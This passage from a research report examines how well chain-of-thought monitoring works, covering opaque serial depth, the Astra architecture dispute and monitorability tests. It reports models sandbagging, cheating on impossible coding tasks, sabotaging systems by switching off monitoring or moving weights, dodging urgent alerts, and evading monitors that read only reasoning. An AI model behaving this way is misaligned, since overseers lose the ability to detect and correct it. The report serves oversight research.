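Some problems seem to resist doubling too. Nobody knows a general way to compute an arbitrary circuit's output without going through it more or less level by level. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) mentions planning in an environment where actions have uncertain results as another problem that shallow circuits probably can't solve. That is encouraging for overseers who want plans to appear in the text, but the theory concerns the hardest cases, and planning to tamper with a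 test may be an easy one.

### Shortcuts that networks learn

Liu and colleagues also tested whether networks learn these shortcuts in training. They trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, including the five cups, at least one network got more than 99% right on new sequences. Training was unstable, so these figures are for the best of 20 attempts. More complex machines needed more layers.

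In those experiments, the training data gave the correct state after every symbol. When the researchers hid many of the states, transformers sometimes failed to learn the five-cup problem, while an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time still learned it. Similarly, in Deng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 Small could learn to multiply without written steps only after it had trained on them.

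Networks that had learned a shortcut for tracking the light switch did worse when presses were more or less common than in training, probably because they were counting presses and the totals were now unfamiliar. They also did badly on longer sequences. Networks that wrote out the state after each symbol, and that the researchers had biased towards recent tokens, performed well under both changes. A compressed method can therefore match the written one on familiar problems and still be less reliable when the problems change.

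### Measuring depth in real models

Counting layers is a crude way to compare models, because developers define layers differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead measure depth by counting successive simple operations, each on at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three if a circuit combines them in pairs.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through something people can interpret. For an ordinary language model, the chain runs from the text the model reads to the next token it writes. If several circuits compute the same function, the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds.

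For Google's Gemma 3 models, these bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest one they examined, with 1 billion weights, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. Longer texts make little difference. Each doubling of the text adds only 20 to the larger figure. The design of the network can make a much greater difference:

| Design | What opaque serial depth mainly grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Number of layers |
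| Network that carries a state from token to token within its layers | Layers plus tokens |
| Latent reasoning such as Coconut's, if nobody can read the latent steps | Layers times latent steps |
| Stored activations that the model keeps rereading and rewriting across separate queries | No fixed limit |

The effects of small design choices are harder to predict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and suggested that such models are likely to be shallower than conventional ones. But in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later calculated a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and only 13,750 for a larger conventional version. Developers would have to calculate the depth of each design separately.

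### What counts as readable

The result also depends on which parts of the computation count as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given part, or examining what training rewarded that part for.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and call their version NLS depth, where NLS stands for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated. A model's output counts as a readable break in the chain only if it meets these conditions:

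- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, which may include computer code or images.
- It contains only tokens that got their meaning from that material, apart from a few with an assigned meaning, such as a marker for the end of the text. Coconut's latent steps fail this condition.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data. Training a model to pack its activations into ordinary-looking sentences would break this rule.

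They add that training must not adjust the output as though it were another layer of the network. In ordinary training, the adjustment stops at each written token because the model either chooses a token or doesn't, with nothing in between to adjust. If training could adjust the output continuously, the output might become useful to the next layer but meaningless to people.

For a standard transformer with L layers, activation lists of length d and a text of S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

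L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, d = 8,192 and about a million tokens, this comes to 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling the text length raises it to 9,000, doubling d to 9,300, and doubling the number of layers to 17,800.

NLS depth allows more complex operations than the DeepMind measure, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Gemma 3 1B, for example, has an NLS depth of at most 1,954, less than half its DeepMind figure.

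Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in their definition can make the measure misleading. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high figure mainly because it repeats a small normalisation many times in each layer. That calculation handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't be doing any hidden planning.

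### DiffusionGemma's two depths

How much step-by-step work fits between readable parts can depend heavily on what counts as readable, as Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing one token at a time. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a blend of the possible tokens weighted by their probabilities. People can read the tokens directly, but reading the blends takes some work.

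Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways and compared it with the Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based:

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if what passes between rounds is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is opaque | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes the model runs all 48 rounds. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third.

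To find out which figure was more appropriate, the researchers restricted each blend to its eight most probable tokens, or to tokens with a probability of at least 3%. Neither restriction lowered the model's scores on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so a short list of tokens could evidently carry all the information it needed. They then examined the tokens in the blends on 800 user prompts. Most of those above the 3% threshold were either guesses at the final token in the same position or one nearby, or close in meaning to it. The lists of eight also contained many tokens that made no sense there, apparently because the model was almost certain of the first and the rest were arbitrary.

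Monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. But reading the state between rounds doesn't fully explain how the model gets from one state to the next. Any token can change in any round, so later text can influence earlier text, and the finished reasoning may not be in the order in which the model worked it out.

DiffusionGemma still has high NLS depth, because pretraining gave the blends no clear human meaning. Sheffield and colleagues accept that researchers can often interpret the blends, but predict that this will become harder as models grow. Engels and colleagues also warn that a lot of outcome-based reinforcement learning could make such states much more opaque. Their experiments are good evidence for this model's figure of 1.1, but a developer planning a larger model couldn't rely on that figure.

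### Loops and full-bandwidth transformers

A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. A block of 60 layers that runs twice is as deep as 120 separate layers, but the developer stores weights for only 60. NLS depth rises in proportion to the number of loops. A model with two loops might be no deeper than some conventional models, but one with 50 loops would be far deeper.

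In one variant, the layers share their stored activations across depths. Early layers could then read results that late layers computed for previous tokens, so the opaque chain of steps would get longer with every token.

Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer has a similar effect by a different route. Gemma 3 1B, as an example of an ordinary model, chooses each token from 262,144 possibilities, so a token carries at most 18 bits of information back to the bottom layer. The top layer's activations are a list of 1,152 numbers with 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in all, and the model discards them once it has chosen the token. A full-bandwidth transformer feeds the whole list back together with the token:

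next input = (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

Here h is the list of activations from the top layer, e is the list of numbers that represents the chosen token, and W₁ and W₂ are learned tables of weights. The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the token controls how much of each number in the transformed list is kept.

The researchers trained models with a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. These models matched or approached ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, while using under 1% more computation per token. The models also tended to write shorter reasoning when they had no template to follow. Wang and colleagues expected this because a model that can carry intermediate results forward in its activations has less need to write them down.

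They point out that the total depth doesn't rise, because producing T tokens still takes T passes through the same layers. But opaque serial depth does rise, because in a full-bandwidth model 282 can return to the bottom layer without appearing in the text, and so can anything the model computes from it. After 1,000 tokens, the longest opaque chain is roughly 1,000 times as long as in a single pass. The model still writes ordinary text, so a reader might not notice the difference.

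### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that the company had used recurrent depth in it. According to Kahn, the technique applied to only part of the network. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who helped develop NLS depth, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

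Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", released in 2023. Hashim noted that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring might get harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on architectural changes, and promised to share more details of Astra's design later. A week later, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated the looped design as a rumour and questioned whether looping had anything to do with hidden reasoning.

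If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra doesn't pass opaque states from token to token over a long text, as Coconut or a full-bandwidth transformer does, because that would multiply its depth many times over. Smaller increases in depth are harder to rule out. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the comparison into a number. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They expect conventional models to take three to four years just to double in depth.

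The effect of doubling the depth depends on the task. For work that must be done strictly in order, twice the depth allows twice as many steps. In a chain of notes like the one in the boxes, a wide enough network can follow 8 links in three rounds and 64 in six. Astra's better results without written reasoning could therefore come partly from a modest increase in depth, but they could also come from better pretraining, and the public evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

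Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared other companies would adopt looping and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was accurate, the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki's reply doesn't resolve that concern, because a developer that has built one loop can add more.

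### Losing written steps without adding depth

A model can also stop writing steps while its depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues designed NLS depth to be unaffected by ordinary training after pretraining, so that developers can calculate it before they train a model. Distillation and reinforcement learning do not change it, even with a severe length penalty, and neither does training that happens to make the chain of thought unintelligible.

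They discuss Deng and colleagues' gradual deletion method as an example. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and the formula gives it an NLS depth of about 800. That depth was the same whether the model wrote about 246 intermediate tokens to multiply two nine-digit numbers or wrote none.

The limit on sequential operations in one pass makes written steps necessary only when a task exceeds it. Multiplication is unlikely to exceed it, because the depth required grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits. GPT-2 Small failed at eleven-digit multiplication once all its written steps were removed, but eleven digits need hardly more depth than nine, so the cause was probably the training or the network's width. A better training method might let the model multiply eleven-digit numbers without written steps.

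Sheffield and colleagues expect that the behaviour overseers fear most, such as planning to run an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, needs a lot of sequential thought. If so, a model with low depth would have to do at least some of the planning in its text. They support this expectation with the general theory of circuits and haven't measured how much depth any such plan requires.

Distillation could also give a shallow model abilities it would not have developed by itself. For instance, a student might learn from a much deeper teacher how to hide messages in its chain of thought, and the student's own NLS depth would look normal. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose the depth of the models they release and whether they used high-depth models as teachers.

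## What a monitor loses when written reasoning shrinks

To find out what overseers lose when a model writes shorter reasoning, researchers give a monitor the text the model writes and check how much the monitor can work out from it. The network's depth can't show this loss because it stays the same when training shortens the text.

### Three kinds of test

Before researchers can score a monitor, they need to know what it should have found. That is hard for questions such as whether a hint influenced a model's answer, because nobody can look up the truth. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues use three kinds of test in which they can establish the truth, at least approximately.

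Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt and compare the model's answers with and without the change. In one test, the model predicts a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and records. The researchers then add the patient's opinion of what is wrong. If the model gives that diagnosis more often after this change, the opinion must have caused the difference, and a monitor should find signs of its influence in the reasoning.

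Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given its average lifetime and the distance it travels in the laboratory. Experts listed three ways to solve it, each based on a different result from relativity. If the model gets the speed right, the monitor has to find at least one of these methods in the text, so a model that wrote only the correct speed would fail. This is like looking for the partial products 282 and 1410 in a calculation of 47 × 36, although the researchers rejected problems that need only simple arithmetic.

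Outcome-property tests check whether a monitor can detect something that researchers can verify from what the model did. For example, researchers set a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly, such as one with an unachievable time limit. If the model's program passes every test anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to flag it.

In each of these tests, the monitor only has to predict the property in question, so the text need not be a full account of the model's computation. The result also depends on the monitor. For example, a monitor that reads only English can't use reasoning written in French. A low score can therefore mean that the text lacks the evidence or that the monitor failed to recognise it.

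### How the score works

Guan and colleagues multiply two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor's true positive rate is the number of runs it correctly flags divided by the number that have the property. Its true negative rate is the number it correctly leaves unflagged divided by the number that lack the property. Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 200 runs, and a monitor flags 32 of those 40 and 8 of the 160 honest runs. Its true positive rate is 0.80 and its true negative rate is 0.95, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.76.

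A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores 0. One that tosses a coin scores 0.25, and one that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of run scores 0.98.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. A monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 160 of the 200 runs, or 80%. If a model cheated in only 10 runs, the same monitor would be 95% accurate. The product of the two rates doesn't change just because a model cheats less often, so researchers can use it to compare models that differ in how often they cheat.

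Intervention tests need an adjustment because some answers would have been the same without the intervention. Suppose a model chooses the hinted option on 25% of multiple-choice questions without seeing the hint and on 85% after seeing it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the hinted answers, but nobody can tell which answers it changed. Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor full credit for true positives if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers. If it flags 53%, its true-positive score is 0.53 / 0.71 = 0.75.

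This rule can overstate a monitor's performance. The figures above would arise if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed at random. The hint would then have produced 94% of the hinted answers, and a monitor could get full credit while missing a quarter of them.

The researchers also tested whether the score would fall when a model's reasoning became harder to monitor. They trained a model to write reasoning that was little help in predicting its later actions. The model's score fell sharply, at first mostly because it wrote much less. Later the length settled but the score kept falling, and some chains of thought contained only a filler word such as "Weasel". When they trained a model to avoid three specific topics, the score fell slightly in only one of 13 evaluations, so a narrow loss is easy to miss without a wide range of tests.

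### More text, and smaller models

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. Guan and colleagues varied this setting and found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answers, and a monitor given everything usually did best.

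There were exceptions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports very low scores on a test of sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with the user. In that test, the model judges whether the writer of an anecdote behaved badly, sometimes after learning that the writer is the user. Monitors also missed many cases in which a model's tools failed and it falsely implied that it had finished the job. Guan and colleagues point out that a model can tell such a simple lie without written reasoning.

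The monitors were all OpenAI models, which may have followed the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily than that of competitors' models. This is less of a problem for the comparison between effort settings, because the same model wrote both the short and the long reasoning.

The length of written reasoning also affects the choice between a large model and a small one, since larger models tend to need fewer steps. OpenAI pretrained a series of models with up to about a 100-fold difference in compute, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers adjusted the effort setting so they could compare equally capable models of different sizes.

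OpenAI found that a small model thinking for longer could generally match a large model at low reasoning effort while being easier to monitor. The small model used more compute in total. If a developer instead used that compute to let the large model think longer, the system would be slightly more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI calls the capability given up for easier monitoring a "monitorability tax".

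The size of the tax is uncertain. The researchers trained each model only once, and one model was well off the trend. They measured capability on the same kinds of tasks as in training, so a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. They also left out the extra time users would wait.

### Conflicting results on length penalties

Experiments that trained models with and without a length penalty have produced conflicting results on whether the penalty makes monitoring harder. We would expect it to if longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

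In *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025), MacDermott and colleagues tested whether a monitor could predict a key hidden variable from a model's reasoning. After controlling for the model's task accuracy, they found that length penalties had no consistent effect on how well the monitor did. They needed this control because a penalty can also make a model worse at its task, and muddled reasoning is harder to monitor whatever its length. Their measure could detect a decline in monitorability, since it fell when they rewarded the model for making the monitor wrong.

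Arora and Zanette's penalty shortened mathematical reasoning with little loss of accuracy, but they reported that it also made the reasoning less faithful. To measure faithfulness, they added a hint to each question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and searched the model's reasoning for words like "Stanford" and "professor".

Other researchers later used almost the same reward on two further models, Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-weight Nemotron Nano, and found the opposite. They trained the models on 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's mathematics problems, then tested them on 5,000 general-knowledge questions with hints. They considered only the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer, and used a language model to judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as grounds for that answer. The more the penalty had shortened a model's mathematical reasoning,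 the more often its reasoning about hinted questions gave the hint as grounds.

| Experiment | What the researchers looked for | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Whether a monitor could predict a key variable | No consistent effect after controlling for accuracy |
| Arora and Zanette | Words from the hint | Faithfulness fell |
| Qwen3-4B and Nemotron Nano | The hint given as grounds for the answer | Faithfulness rose |

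The last two seem to conflict largely because they define faithfulness differently. A model might note the professor's choice of C, write that it will think for itself, and then answer C. A keyword search would count this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the hint, but the judge would count it as unfaithful because it denies the hint's influence. Shorter reasoning also has less room for passing mentions of a hint, so the keyword count could fall even if the model disclosed the real basis for its answers no less often.

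The later researchers tested this explanation on the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. They closely reproduced the earlier results for all but one model when they used the older definition, but when they used their own, faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the rates considerably, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure.

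The researchers considered whether faithfulness had improved only because the penalty led the model to give more short answers, which were already the most faithful. For the most heavily penalised Qwen model, this could explain at most about 41% of the improvement. Its reasoning was still more faithful than the original model's at equal length, and they could not explain why.

A result like this is reassuring about hints, but it is weak evidence about intermediate steps. "The professor says C, so I'll answer C" is faithful, but it contains no working to check. In a smaller experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked how many spelling mistakes it contained. The original model recited every word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, the model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had gone through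 the text by paragraph and declared each one free of mistakes. A reader could see that the model had taken a shortcut, but could no longer see where it had overlooked the mistake. With about 100 attempts per model, the drop in accuracy could be partly chance.

### When brevity conflicts with the task

The severity of a penalty, and the task it applies to, may matter more than whether there is a penalty at all. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, divide the training reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the text of the reasoning. The two parts can relate in three ways:

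- They conflict if text that earns a high reward cannot describe the computation that the task requires. This happens when cheating earns points and writing about cheating loses them.
- They are independent if the model can satisfy both and still describe what it is doing. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, since a model can announce in capitals that it is going to cheat.
- They are aligned if writing better text also leads to better output, as when the reward favours sound steps in a derivation.

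Researchers at Google DeepMind expected monitorability to fall only when rewards conflicted. They tested this on a coding task with hidden backdoors and a task that requires a model to track a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to learn from.

One of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty. To track the coins, the model had to write down their states as it went, but the penalty left no room to do that in ordinary words. The model switched to abbreviations, and a monitor could no longer be sure that the abbreviations referred to coins.

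This may explain why milder penalties did no consistent harm. A model can satisfy a mild penalty by dropping repetition, but a stricter penalty might force it to abbreviate 282 and 1410 or leave them out. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model under penalties of different strengths and recording which kinds of step disappear under each.

Kaufmann and colleagues mainly consider work that the model does in its text. A model can also satisfy a length penalty by doing more work in its layers, as GPT-2 Small did when researchers gradually deleted its written steps. The text would then be short and clear, with no suspicious abbreviations, but the partial products would still be missing.

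### Gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning without a length penalty can make reasoning easier to monitor, even though the reward doesn't depend on monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models on tasks whose answers a program can check, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They then gave the models questions with and without hints and calculated the same kind of score as Guan and colleagues.

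Most of the improvement came early, and its size depended on the training data. These are averages for the two models, where the second column shows any further gain over the best score from the first 300 steps:

| Training data | Gain in score, first 300 steps | Further gain, next 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
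| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Guan and colleagues saw something similar in two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at first and then largely held steady, except for a considerable drop midway through the Codex run. In both runs, it roughly tracked the length of the reasoning. Two runs are a small sample, and the researchers still expect that enough reinforcement learning could teach a model to compress its text.

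One result in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* seems to contradict the rule that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. When Xiong and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, its average monitorability score was 0.36. The score was 0.34 with a limit of 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although the longer limits made the model slightly more accurate. The researchers suggest that a generous limit encourages rambling, repetitive reasoning.

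Guan and colleagues varied how long trained models thought, while Xiong and colleagues varied how much a model could write during training. A limit on writing during training might therefore improve monitorability even if a trained model is easier to monitor when it thinks for longer. The evidence for the training effect comes from one model with 1.5 billion weights, so the effect may not hold in large models.

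Higher scores also don't necessarily mean that the model relies more on what it writes. Xiong and colleagues measured attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Models with higher scores drew more on the question, both while reasoning and while answering, and their answers tended to draw less on the reasoning. A model that draws more on the question is more likely to mention a hint in it, which would raise the score even if the written steps had little to do with the answer.

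The researchers checked for this by altering the end of a piece of reasoning and seeing whether the model changed its answer to match. For Qwen3-4B, the results agreed well with the monitorability scores on most tasks. For the smaller model, they agreed on mathematics but varied more on general questions.

These models were less monitorable on harder questions. On a set of logic puzzles, their monitorability scores fell as the puzzles got larger. A harder task should force a model to do more of its reasoning in writing, but this helps a monitor only if the model is able to do that reasoning. Xiong and colleagues think that when the models could not work out the answers, they may have been relying on the hints without saying so.

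### Astra under ordinary conditions

The experiments described so far used small models or models from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same kinds of test to Astra, a much more capable model, and compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the results that follow, nobody asked the models to avoid detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also the monitor.

Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Astra's chain of thought was also empty or nearly empty more often. When OpenAI ran both models at medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's and its scores were lower on almost every test. This supports the claim that oversight depended on the missing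 text.

The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. Its testers could generally follow the raw reasoning, but more of the phrases were unclear. They expect that the right context would clarify some of these phrases but not others. Their tests covered single exchanges, and they have preliminary signs that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible late in long tasks.

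People outside OpenAI may lose more, because they often have to rely on summaries of the reasoning. The institute found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyber operations, so a monitor that relied on them would have had little to read, however clear the original text was.

Weaker monitoring also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but part of the drop could also come from misconduct that the monitor missed. Readers therefore need the monitorability score to interpret the number of flags.

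### Comparing the models at equal length

OpenAI compared Astra and Sol at equal effort to measure the gap between their scores, and at equal length to find how much of that gap comes from Astra writing less. In an invented example, Sol typically writes 3,000 tokens and scores 0.80, while Astra writes 1,000 and scores 0.50. If Sol also scored 0.50 when it wrote only 1,000 tokens, length alone would account for the gap, and OpenAI could probably close it by making Astra think for longer. If Sol scored 0.65 at 1,000 tokens, length would account for only half of the gap. The other half would come from what Astra writes in its 1,000 tokens, and longer reasoning might not close it.

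The real results include both patterns:

| Test | Astra compared with Sol at longer, equal lengths |
|---|---|
| Harmful side tasks hidden in ordinary work | Gap largely closes |
| Impossible coding tasks | Gap largely closes |
| Diagnosis with and without a piece of evidence | Gap largely closes |
| Diagnosis with the patient's opinion added | Astra remains harder to monitor |
| Destructive actions | Astra remains harder to monitor |

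In the last two tests, the intervention changed Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra wrote down seemed unrelated to the intervention. Such reasoning can be long and orderly without helping a monitor identify what caused the answer.

At shorter lengths, the models' wording sometimes differed too. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol's reasoning tended to describe a trick openly as a way around a restriction, while Astra's often described the same trick as ordinary modular programming. OpenAI considers Astra's wording mildly euphemistic but not necessarily deliberate concealment. Most of the gap on this test at short lengths came from the monitor's threshold for flagging text as suspicious, so a better monitor might close some of it.

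Equal-length comparisons can make the loss look smaller than it is in practice. People who use Astra at medium effort get its usual short reasoning, not the longer version that closes the gap. The comparison at short lengths also leaves out empty chains of thought, which give a monitor nothing to read. These comparisons help explain the drop, but a developer deciding whether its monitors still work needs the scores at the settings people use.

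### Whether greater intelligence explains the drop

Tomek Korbak, who was first author on the 2025 position paper and now works at OpenAI, attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct training pressure on the chain of thought or changes to the architecture. On this view, Astra writes less because it can do more in its layers. Korbak has also found that, over several generations of OpenAI models, those that reason better without writing have more control over what they write.

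Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepts that greater capability accounts for much of the drop but doubts that it accounts for all of it. He gives several reasons:

- The drop is larger than the trend from earlier models would suggest, and he knows of nobody who predicted it.
- In March, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning. During Astra's training, that control increased, so something about the training or the model must have changed.
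- Astra uses some recurrent depth, although OpenAI says that this has had little effect on monitoring.
- Other changes could have contributed. The pretraining data may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought, or OpenAI may have put pressure on the reasoning by accident, as Anthropic once did.

He also notes that the losses are concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as tests of destructive actions, but concedes that greater capability could also produce this pattern.

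The argument from the trend is the weakest, because it rests on only a few generations of models, and monitorability need not decline smoothly. The reversal during reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss, but the tests behind it measure whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning. That ability may have a different cause from how much the model writes without such instructions.

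In some tests, OpenAI's results at equal length fit Korbak's explanation. If the gap closes when Astra writes more, the main change is that it normally writes less, as expected of a model that needs less text. Greater capability might even explain the result of the test with the patient's opinion. The opinion in that test is always the correct diagnosis, so a better model could find real support for it in the records and give that as its reason. Capability alone less obviously explains why the reasoning behind destructive actions would be less informative at equal length.

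"Intelligence" is also a broad cause. A model can become more capable through better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or a new architecture, and each might affect its writing differently. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, lists more specific causes. One is that models have become better at working without written reasoning. Another is that they now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they train from the text they try to leave alone.

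OpenAI could help answer the question by training versions of a model that differ in only one of these respects. If a training choice caused part of the drop, developers can reverse that choice. If the whole drop comes from capability, each better model is likely to be harder to monitor through its text, which is why Mowshowitz considers that the worse possibility.

### What actions still reveal

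Monitors that also see a model's actions keep much of their ability to detect misbehavior. When instructed to evade a monitor that reads only its chain of thought, Astra does so better than Sol. But when Astra had to sabotage OpenAI's systems during ordinary coding work in tests, a sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. The sabotage involved steps such as switching off monitoring or moving protected model weights, and a monitor can see the commands for these steps even if the model never writes about them.

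OpenAI now runs this kind of monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, and says it takes significant computing power. In the sabotage tests, monitors that rank alerts by urgency were less dependable than the sensitive monitor. Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert, which pages OpenAI's security team.

A monitor that saw only actions and final answers scored consistently higher on Astra than on Sol. Part of this is a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledge a hint or a patient's opinion. The gains mean less in other tests. In one, the monitor did better on Astra only because Astra concealed its misconduct less skilfully than Sol. In another, the difference came mainly from two of Sol's runs, where the monitor got the order of events wrong because of the long reasoning.

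These gains did not make up for the loss of text. Even when the monitor could see everything, it generally scored lower for Astra than for Sol. The monitor with near-perfect results on sabotage could read the chain of thought as well as the actions, so those results don't show that actions alone would be enough. In Guan and colleagues' broader set of tests, monitors that saw only actions did poorly.

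How much a monitor can learn from actions depends on what it is meant to detect. Sabotage has to change something in the world, while a biased diagnosis may look exactly like an unbiased one. In one test, Guan and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions about dangerous technical knowledge and told it that a high level of knowledge would prevent its release. In one run, the model wrote "So choose C to be wrong." Its only action was to answer C, which would look the same as an honest mistake.

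Written reasoning can also help a monitor make better use of computing power. When OpenAI let monitors reason for longer, their scores improved faster if they could read the chain of thought than if they saw only actions. A developer without the text could try to compensate with more powerful monitors, but each increase in computing power would probably improve monitoring less.

Written reasoning can also warn a monitor earlier. A plan to delete a database may appear in the chain of thought several steps before the command that carries it out, which gives the monitor time to intervene. A monitor that sees only actions has to recognise the danger from the preparatory steps or block the command itself before it runs.

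## Ways to keep or replace the missing steps

The argument about oversight fails if something else can replace the missing steps. Developers could train a model to write informative reasoning again, or design it so that it can do less reasoning without writing it down. They could try to read the latent steps from its activations. For some tasks, they could also check only the finished work.

### Training for informative reasoning

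A monitor that reads a chain of thought is trying to predict something about the model's output, such as whether a program rigs its tests. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much the text can help. They use mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If I is the information that the chain adds about the property, beyond what the prompt already reveals, then reading the chain can raise a perfect monitor's accuracy by at most

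√(2I)

With I = 0.02 (using natural logarithms), the gain is at most 20 percentage points. The chain doesn't help the monitor at all if I = 0, even if it is clearly written.

A chain of thought can be informative about the output in general but not about the property being monitored. If an agent writes that it will use Python and a loop, a reader can predict much of the program but not whether it rigs the tests. Real monitors also do worse than a perfect one because they may misread the reasoning, or they may misjudge the output even when they know exactly what it will be. Using a copy of the model as the monitor prevents misreading, because the copy gets from text to output in the same way, but overseers would then have to trust the copy.

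Developers often can't predict which property will matter. In a follow-up paper, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore reward a chain for how much it reveals about the whole output. The model answers each question several times, and each attempt earns

(1/T) × (log p − log p̄)

Here p is the probability of the attempt's output given the attempt's own chain, p̄ is that output's probability averaged over all the chains the model wrote for the question, and T is the number of tokens in the output.

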